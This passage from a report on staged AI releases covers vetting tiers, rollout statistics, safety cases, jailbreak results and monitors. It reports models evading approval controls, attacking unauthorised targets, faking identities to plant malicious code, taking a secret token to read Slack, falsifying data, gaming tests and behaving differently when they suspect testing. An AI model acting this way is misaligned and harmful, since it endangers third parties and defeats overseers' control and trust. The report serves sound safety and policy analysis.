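Anthropic's improvements are also hard to interpret. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic began allowing searches for vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. This drop and the 85% drop in biology are both relative to a deliberately strict starting point, and they do not measure how much legitimate work Anthropic still blocks.

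Users who apply for fewer restrictions face other burdens. Anthropic requires a physical identity document from individual applicants to its Cyber Verification Program and may ask for a live selfie. A small firm without recognised credentials, such as a testing accreditation, can get Red Team Access for authorised attacks only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can provide recent evidence of client work. These are reasonable signs of a real business, but a talented newcomer may have none of them.

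An organisation approved for Red Team Access can give it to up to 75 people. The limit is 25 for Specialized Access, the highest tier. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic's classifiers may still block approved users' permitted work while the company adjusts them.

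### Many verified defenders or a small chosen group?

OpenAI argues for verifying many people on the grounds that weak software is everywhere, so the people who need to repair it are too. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI also expected other developers to release capable models soon, including some with downloadable weights, so defenders who waited for perfect safeguards might face attackers who already had similar tools.

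The case for a small group is that every extra account is one more that an attacker could steal or obtain by lying. A developer can examine 50 organisations in depth, but not 50,000. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it said that building safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to block defenders was a major challenge. Until it had such safeguards, choosing who got access let it give them a more useful model.

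The two companies' policies have since become more alike. OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for approved organisations, while Anthropic accepts individual applicants at its lowest tier, Defense Access. Their positions have reversed in one respect, because an independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 with relaxed cyber safeguards but cannot get equivalent access to GPT-6.2 Astra by applying for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

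Both companies now verify many people for defensive work and allow far fewer to develop attacks. This division makes sense because most defenders need to find and repair flaws, while only some need to prove that an attack works. The companies still write the criteria themselves, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers instead.

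### Abilities that a filter cannot separate

Gating works best when a dangerous request looks different from a harmless one. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often make the same requests. Biology has the same problem. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier can use the wording and the rest of the conversation, but a skilled attacker can make both look like ordinary research.

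Developers therefore have to decide which abilities to block, and they can change that decision later. In June, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report led the US government to impose export controls on the model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. By September, Anthropic was letting every Fable 5.1 user search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits, so much of what had counted as a bypass in June was now allowed. Anthropic had found that weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, so the marginal risk may have been small from the start.

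Another weakness of rerouting is that the fallback model keeps improving too. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 also did better than Mythos 5.1 at designing proteins. Anthropic has to safeguard its Opus models as well, and the Cyber Verification Program now covers them. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards ran on the fallback model.

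### Stolen accounts and harm without a malicious user

An identity check establishes who applied for access, but someone else may later use the account. A criminal who takes over a verified account gets its permissions and may look like an ordinary defender until the requests become unusual. OpenAI responded by requiring individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys from September, and it accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access on 15 December, because anyone who obtains a stolen key can use it.

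These measures make theft harder but do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Vetting also doesn't make the model more reliable. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so Anthropic expects them to be about equally well aligned. In Anthropic's tests, version 5.1 could still sometimes get around the approval steps meant to control its actions. A classifier looking for criminal requests might not flag anything if an honest customer asked for routine work and the model then exceeded its instructions.

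Reducing refusals for trusted users may increase this danger, because the model is then less likely to stop before doing something destructive. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It urged Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model carries them out, and to keep security work away from the open internet and important live systems. Such controls limit what the model can do, whoever is using it. Vetting customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the OpenAI model responsible had no outside users.

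## What can a staged rollout reveal before everyone has the model?

A staged rollout can reveal common problems, such as an easy way around the safeguards or a filter that blocks too much legitimate work. It is much worse at showing that dangerous misuse is rare. If 50 organisations use a model and nobody sees any abuse, up to about 6% of similar organisations might still abuse it. The general public may also behave worse than a vetted group, and careful abusers may escape notice.

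### Conditions for advancing and retreating

Each new group in a staged rollout brings tasks and behaviour that the developer's own tests missed. The developer should decide beforehand which results would justify widening access and which would require narrowing it again. Otherwise, a developer under commercial pressure can treat any ambiguous result as a reason to continue.

A developer could hire testers to try to misuse the model from approved accounts, and widen access only if its monitors catch a preset share of those attempts. It could narrow access if it confirms that even one user has obtained a working attack on a critical system.

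OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains parts of such a scheme. For each safeguard, OpenAI picks a way to measure how well it works and a level it should reach. If the company finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing, it will check the evidence and review whether its protections are sufficient, but it does not commit to narrowing access in the meantime.

Companies also release products gradually because their servers cannot handle everyone at once, or because a waiting list attracts attention. A government may ask for a limited start, as the US government did with OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. From outside, these rollouts can look like a test of safeguards, but a company that widens access on fixed dates as long as its servers have capacity is only managing demand. A rollout tests safeguards only if staff are looking for failures and would change their plans if they found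 any.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, which lets the model act in a user's browser, tested safeguards, mainly against prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or other content. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Anthropic as saying that internal testing could not replicate "the full complexity of how people browse in the real world". The company wanted to discover new kinds of attack and improve its detectors before offering the product more widely. Anthropic later reported that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time with Opus 4.8. Those were internal tests built on known techniques, so the figure doesn't cover the unfamiliar attacks that the pilot was meant to find.

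### The four releases of GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Over nine months it released four versions, each with more parameters than the last.

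| Month in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the training data and training code |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Announced research with four organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Released a detector for text written by GPT-2 |

OpenAI paused between releases to give people time to study each version and its effects. Before the May release, it considered how easily various users could produce coherent text, what people were already doing with the model, and how soon others would build something similar. OpenAI also considered experts' guesses about uses it could not observe. It did not set a numerical threshold for any of these factors.

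In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, could change its plan to release the full model. Among the partners, Cornell University was studying how easily people are fooled by machine-generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was testing the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well software could detect its output.

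By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no instances of misuse. Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

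The results on detecting the model's text were less reassuring. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use on its own. It released the full model anyway, so reliable detection was evidently not a condition for release. Other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

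OpenAI was also testing a different model at each stage. Months without visible misuse of the 355-million-parameter version revealed little about a model four times as large. The partners who had the full model could provide more relevant evidence, but there were few of them. Developers now commonly give the same model to successively larger groups instead, so what they learn from one group applies more directly to the next.

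### Was the caution unnecessary?

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of a similar model, Grover.

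In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a system it had treated with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected. He argued that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared lessons each time, consistent with its later approach. He feared that under the new account, people would have to prove a danger was imminent before the company took their concerns seriously.

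The critics were right that GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. The delay's possible effect was also limited, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. But the lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the caution was needed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and the delay may have prevented some misuse. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made a better argument for the staged release, which was that AI developers would need past examples when they had to handle much more serious research.

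### From published weights to server access

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every step, so if it had stopped the rollout at any point, people would have kept the copies they had already downloaded. Stability AI faced a similar problem in 2022. It planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

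Research on release increasingly focused on keeping control after the first users arrive. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compared access through a developer's servers to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved customers could use, was an early example. Withholding part of the software works less well. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the code needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online.

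*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after publishing unflattering results. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage and noted that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. More recently, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposed narrowing access as a model's capability rises and making access depend on demonstrated safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists release decisions among the field's unsettled problems.

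### What zero cases of abuse can show

Suppose each user independently has the same probability, p, of abusing the model in a way that the developer would notice. The chance that none of n users does so is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if the developer sees no abuse among n users, the 95% upper bound on the abuse rate is about 3/n.

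If a staged rollout to n users produces no incidents, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without any deaths or complications. It works for groups of more than 30. For 50 organisations the bound is 3/50, or 6%, and for 3,000 users it is 0.1%.

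If 6% of organisations would abuse the model, a group of 50 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no abuse. A trial of 50 with no abuse therefore puts an upper bound of about 6% on the abuse rate, at roughly 95% confidence, though the actual rate could be zero. Even a low bound can allow for many abusers once a model has a million customers.

| Users with no abuse seen | Upper bound on abuse rate | Abusers per million customers at that rate |
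|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a RAND calculation that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is three divided by 275 million.

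### Why the true risk may be higher

The bound applies only to people like those in the early group. Anthropic hand-picked the Project Glasswing partners, who knew the company was monitoring them, so their good behaviour is very weak evidence of how an anonymous customer with a stolen credit card would behave. A thousand staff at one organisation also don't count as a thousand independent users, because they share managers and security rules. Admitting a random sample of ordinary customers would give better evidence about the public, but it would let in the people whom vetting is supposed to exclude. Attackers might also behave well until they have a use for the model.

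Even within the early group, the developer may miss abuse. A user can ask for help that looks like defensive work and carry out the attack later on another computer. If monitors detect only a share d of abusers, the upper bound on the share of abusers among users rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). If monitors catch one abuser in ten, no detected abuse among 3,000 users supports a bound of 1% rather than 0.1%. A developer can estimate d by having testers secretly misuse the model, though real attackers may be better at hiding.

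A staged rollout reveals least about rare catastrophes. If one user in a million would use the model to cause mass deaths, a developer would need to observe about three million users without such an incident to put an upper bound of one in a million on the rate, and by then the model would be in general use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no harmful answers should change a person's beliefs. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts or to 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. For harm rates below roughly one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds of the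 higher rate.

Developers can partly compensate for small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model hadn't given one. They measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts, and projected the trend to much larger numbers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, and the misuse experiments did not include attackers who adapted to the model's refusals. It therefore does not correct for the selection of trustworthy users.

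### When a quiet stage justifies a wider one

An early stage with no reported problems is good evidence that common failures are absent. If a filter wrongly interrupted one session in twenty, even a small group would soon notice. Such a stage can therefore justify admitting a somewhat larger group of similar users under the same monitoring. It does not justify opening the model to unvetted users or switching off the monitors, and it cannot establish that catastrophic misuse is acceptably rare. Those conclusions need other evidence, such as the results of determined attacks on the safeguards by experts.

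The stage must also last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra to paying customers within days of giving it to the first Daybreak organisations. A few days can expose frequent false alarms, but not an attack that takes months to prepare.

When a harm is rare, observing it is more informative than not observing it. In Kaur's example of a 520-prompt test, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than no harmful answers if the harm rate in question is below about 0.13%. A developer should therefore need much less evidence to narrow access than to widen it.

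Staged rollouts have a drawback even when they work, because a real user has to abuse the model before the developer can learn from it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities "before being fully mitigated". A developer can accept that for spam or a faulty filter and correct the problem before the next stage, but safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon have to work before the first outside user gets access.

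## What evidence should be enough to end a hold?

A developer has enough evidence to end a hold when tests support every claim the planned release depends on and the results meet a standard the developer set before seeing them. OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor. But it had not published a measurable standard for how safe the model had to be, and one group of outside testers had only three days with the model.

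### Six claims that could justify a release

| Claim | Test that supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not crossed the threshold | Experts try to draw out the dangerous ability, using a version that rarely refuses | They may fail to find an ability that the model has |
| Malicious users cannot extract the ability | Skilled attackers try to get past the refusals and filters | People keep inventing new attacks |
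| Monitoring stops misuse in time | Staff plant examples of misuse and measure how many the monitors catch, and how fast | Real attackers may hide better, and one answer can do harm before anyone reacts |
| The admitted users are trustworthy | Staff check identities, audit accounts and send in fake applicants | A criminal can steal an honest user's account |
| The model will not cause harm on its own | The model does realistic work in which breaking a rule would help it | It may behave better when it suspects a test |
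| The weights are secure | A hired team tries to steal them | A government may have better hackers |

A developer doesn't need all six claims. If the model lacks the dangerous ability, the others matter much less. If it has the ability, the developer needs to argue that it can deal with malicious users by blocking them, catching them, admitting only trustworthy people, or some mixture of these. The developer also needs to show that the model will behave safely and that its weights are secure, whoever the users are.

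### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument for a release that others can check. The UK's AI Security Institute ties the argument to "a particular training or deployment context". The context matters because a model can be safe with one group of users and dangerous with another.

The author starts with a claim about one release. For Astra, the claim might be that releasing the model to paying customers, with its advanced cyber abilities blocked, creates no unacceptable risk of severe harm. The author divides this into smaller claims until each one is supported by a test result or other evidence. For example, the claim that malicious users cannot extract the blocked abilities might be divided into claims about known attacks, new attacks, and work spread across several accounts. Readers can then see which claims lack evidence.

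Laying out the argument this way also makes it easier to see how doubts about separate claims combine. Suppose a release depends on three independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Much of the public research consists of templates and examples. In 2024, AISI began sketching safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on loss of control. That November, it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities, which covers only part of a full safety case. In May 2025, it published an example about safeguards against misuse, which suits a model that has a dangerous ability.

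Some developers already write such arguments, including Google DeepMind in its safety cases and OpenAI in its internal Safeguards Reports. The company that wants to release the model usually writes the safety case, so it may choose favourable evidence or stop looking too soon. A long, tidy argument can also persuade people without containing much evidence. A company could reduce both problems by paying a separate team to write the case against release.

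### Can more testing clear the model?

The simplest way to end a hold is to find that the model never crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical in cybersecurity partly because the model could not attack hardened targets from start to finish by itself. For Astra, further testing instead confirmed the suspicion that the model had crossed the threshold.

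A low score may understate what a model can do. On a 60-question test of hands-on biology knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But Astra had refused many of the questions. To estimate the highest plausible score, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%.

AISI also found that an AI agent's measured ability changed when it was allowed to use more computing. AISI found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. METR, a non-profit that tests models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in its tests so often that METR did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities reliable.

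Somebody also has to choose the score that counts as dangerous. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology after it scored below the chosen cutoff on four tests. It scored 0.528 on predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble, where the cutoff was 0.600. The other three tests were new, and OpenAI set their cutoffs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, an approach it calls preliminary. The cutoffs are informed guesses, so a score just below one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

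### How well does Astra refuse harmful requests?

Astra's main result on misuse comes from a fixed set of cyber requests that other AI models wrote to trick earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The 95% confidence interval for Astra is 88.4% to 94.4%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because the attacks targeted its predecessors. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so training against known attackers does not fully explain the score. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other protections used in normal deployment, so the 91.5% measures only one layer of the safeguards.

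An average like this is not a guarantee, because attackers can try again. Suppose the model refuses each try with a probability of 0.915, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it refuses ten tries in a row is 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%, so an attacker would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. (It is a coincidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate was also 59%.)

| Refusal rate per try | Success in 1 try | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 |
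|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 41% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 91.5% | 8.5% | 59% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

This calculation illustrates one layer of protection and does not estimate how often real attacks succeed. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the table shows, and one who keeps repeating a trick the model detects will succeed less often.

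A second safeguard that independently stopped four out of five of the requests that got past the model would cut the ten-try figure from 59% to about 16%. But an attack that gets past the model may also get past the second safeguard, particularly if the safeguard is also an AI model reading the same text.

OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed 20 separate successes and each try had an 8.5% chance of working, they would need about 235 tries on average. The model would refuse about 215 of those, giving the developer many chances to notice the account. A universal jailbreak is a much bigger threat than a single harmful answer because it works at every step, so the attacker avoids these refusals.

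OpenAI used a stricter measure in another test, where attackers could adjust their approach during a conversation. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt, and Astra did better than earlier models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used a similar measure for prompt injection. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to under 9% for Astra. A release decision should use measures like these, because an attacker may need only one success.

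### How hard did people try to break the safeguards?

OpenAI reported a large testing effort for both models, but the figures do not measure the same thing.

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | More than 700,000 GPU-hours | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work |
| Private attack teams | Four, for more than a month | Four, for a period OpenAI did not give |
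| What the private teams found | Weaknesses that OpenAI says it addressed before launch | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |
| AISI's attacks on misuse safeguards | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI reported no such test |

A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one AI chip, so 700,000 GPU-hours would take a single chip about 80 years. The smaller figure for Astra covers only the computing used by Astra itself, not by the models attacking it, and OpenAI says its newer attacking models get more out of the same computing. The smaller figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less.

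Even a very large search for jailbreaks can miss a lot. The best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found for GPT-5.6 barely reduced the model's ability. When the safeguards were not blocking anything, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made changes.

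That zero applies only to that one attack. AISI found other universal jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI gave AISI information an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including the wording of its policies and live feedback from its filters. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak and released the model, although AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

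OpenAI therefore cannot have required that experts be unable to break GPT-5.6's safeguards before it released the model. It may have reasonably decided that making attacks slow and risky was enough for a model that was not Critical. But a Critical model needs a higher standard, and OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing. The results from the four private teams are encouraging, but a repeat of AISI's attacks would have been better evidence, since AISI had broken the previous model's safeguards every time.

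### Monitors, trusted users and stolen weights

Monitoring lets a developer tolerate some failed refusals if it catches the misuse before any serious harm. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's misuse monitors on a deliberately difficult set of cases, and they caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cyber cases. Missing about one in five cyber cases may be acceptable if an attacker has to get past the monitors hundreds of times, but not if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm.

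A monitor's speed matters as much as the share of misaligned actions it catches. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra runs alongside the model instead of checking each action before it happens, so the model can do damage before the monitor intervenes. In one developer interface, the monitor can send an alert for some requests but cannot pause the work. Monitoring was also less reliable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

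Checking whether trusted users can be relied on is harder than measuring how often a model refuses requests. A developer can count how many fake applicants its staff approve, or time how quickly they notice that someone has taken over a test account. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside an approved purpose among the threats from trusted users, but it has published no results from such tests for Astra. Good behaviour by early users adds a little evidence, mostly about common problems.

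OpenAI also did not report any test in which someone tried to steal Astra's weights. It described encryption, limits on who can reach the model, restrictions on outgoing data and programmes against dishonest staff, but a description doesn't show whether these protections work. A company has good reasons to keep the details of such a test secret, though it could still publish who ran it and whether they got the weights.

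### Will the model stay within its task?

OpenAI built several tests in which Astra could get further by ignoring a limit. In one, a second AI model had just blocked an action as unsafe. In another, Astra encountered a warning or an access barrier in an office setting. The most demanding test followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and put an easier target in the surrounding test system, which Astra was not supposed to attack.

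| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around the blocked action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past the warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in a simulated workplace, under its usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks to see what each model would do next. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Astra's rate was 0.063%, which would mean more than 600 serious flags a day at a million tasks a day. OpenAI cautions that customers' work differs from its staff's.

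These are large improvements, but AISI's test was less reassuring. It put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it created fake identities and made honest contributions to an open-source project, so that the developers would trust it enough to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

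Clear instructions therefore helped a great deal, but users don't always give them. OpenAI reported AISI's results in the system card but left them out of the seven-point safety overview it published the same day. That overview described Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both accounts can be accurate because the tests covered different behaviour, but a claim that a model is better aligned in general needs to hold up in tests that its developer didn't write.

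The main doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra would do the same in the real world. Nothing in the test was real, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that this might be so. If it attacked only when it believed the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

A real incident makes the result harder to dismiss. In July, AISI ran cyber tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 cases in 122 attempts, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. It created an account on GitHub, a site where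 programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm. It was unclear how far the model understood that the people were real.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model scored poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The model was more prone than earlier ones to deception and to going beyond its task. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reports the second problem. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI takes these tests seriously. Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

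### Deadlines, access and home-made tests

Outside testers need enough time to find problems and enough access to understand them. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra, but had both high-volume access and visible model reasoning for only two of those days. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

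Apollo did not treat this as substantial evidence that Astra was aligned. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples showed signs of test awareness, and Apollo thought the testing period was too short. AISI had not finished testing Astra as an agent when the model launched.

Before ending a hold, a developer should wait for the results of any test that could change its decision. In practice, the planned launch date tends to determine how much testing happens. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient two days before the release, while it was still running a new wave of test attacks on them. Those attacks may have found nothing that changed the decision, but the company had stated its conclusion before they were over.

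Developers also design many of the tests their models must pass. This is partly unavoidable, because developers know their systems best and some tests would be too dangerous to publish. But developers tend to test for the failures they already have in mind. OpenAI's test with the planted target closely followed the Hugging Face breach, and Astra passed it perfectly. AISI looked for a different kind of attack and found it in 12% of runs.

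There is a similar contrast in biology. Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak test, even without the surrounding safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on, and it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should. The gap shows how much a score depends on who chooses the requests, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's test was too easy, because the two tests used different requests.

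A developer's own tests can also be faulty. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick out working designs without being told how many there were. Some versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found the mistake by reading the models' work and retired the test. An outside team with access to the same records could catch errors like this before they affect a decision.

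### No number for "sufficient"

OpenAI published no minimum score for Astra's safeguards, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a score of 85% on the refusal test would have delayed the release. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, went on sale with a score of 79.8%.

Without a pass mark, an improvement over the last model can be mistaken for proof of safety. Astra is much harder to trick than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is much more dangerous when someone succeeds. If each successful attack does ten times as much damage, halving the number of successful attacks still leaves the expected harm five times as high as before.

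Choosing a number is difficult because nobody knows how many people will attack a model, how persistent they will be, or how much damage each success would do. A number can also create false confidence if the test behind it is poor. But a developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, and writing that level down lets other people challenge it.

### What to announce before the tests begin

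A useful condition for ending a hold is specific enough that two people looking at the same results would usually agree on whether the model had met it.

| What to settle in advance | Example for a model like Astra |
|---|---|
| What the developer will release | The final model and safeguards, for paying customers, with advanced cyber work blocked |
| Resistance to misuse | No working attack on a hardened system in 300 campaigns, each with up to 1,000 requests |
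| Monitoring | The monitors catch 95% of planted serious misuse within ten minutes |
| The model's own behaviour | No more than one serious breach in 10,000 realistic tasks, half of them written by outsiders |
| Security of the weights | A hired team with an ordinary employee's access fails to copy them |
| Outside testing | Two independent teams get four weeks with the final version and may publish their findings |
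| Repairs | A fix counts only if new attacks fail as well as the original one |
| Unfinished tests | The developer treats them as failed |
| After release | One confirmed attack on a critical system narrows access immediately |

The misuse test counts whole campaigns because an attacker can make many requests. If 300 campaigns all fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the success rate of attackers like the testers. A developer that expects thousands of serious attackers needs a larger test, because 1% is too high.

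OpenAI's replay of staff tasks was already large enough to check the model's own behaviour against a limit of one in 10,000. Astra's rate of serious flags was about six in 10,000, so it would have exceeded that limit unless most of the flags were false alarms.

The developer should also announce which tests count towards ending a hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests that inform a Critical finding from those that are only "informational". This makes it harder for OpenAI to emphasise whichever results look best, and publishing the list before running the tests would make it harder still.

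One objection is that developers would train their models to pass the tests. To guard against this, they could publish the standard but keep the questions secret, and let outsiders write new ones for each model. Tests also go out of date quickly, as several of OpenAI's have. A developer should be free to replace them, but should explain the change before seeing the new results. It should also treat the condition for ending a hold as a minimum, so that it can still hold a model back if something unexpected turns up.

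Under these rules, AISI's unfinished tests alone would have blocked the release OpenAI planned. Because the tests concerned Astra's work as an agent, OpenAI could still have released the model for conversation and short tasks, then added long, unsupervised work once it had the results.

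## When has the US government decided who may use a held model?

The US government decided who could use a held model twice in June 2026. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of customers whose names officials had seen. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed, while OpenAI was legally free to refuse. Since August the government has reviewed new models under a voluntary framework that it has not published.

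### The executive order of 2 June

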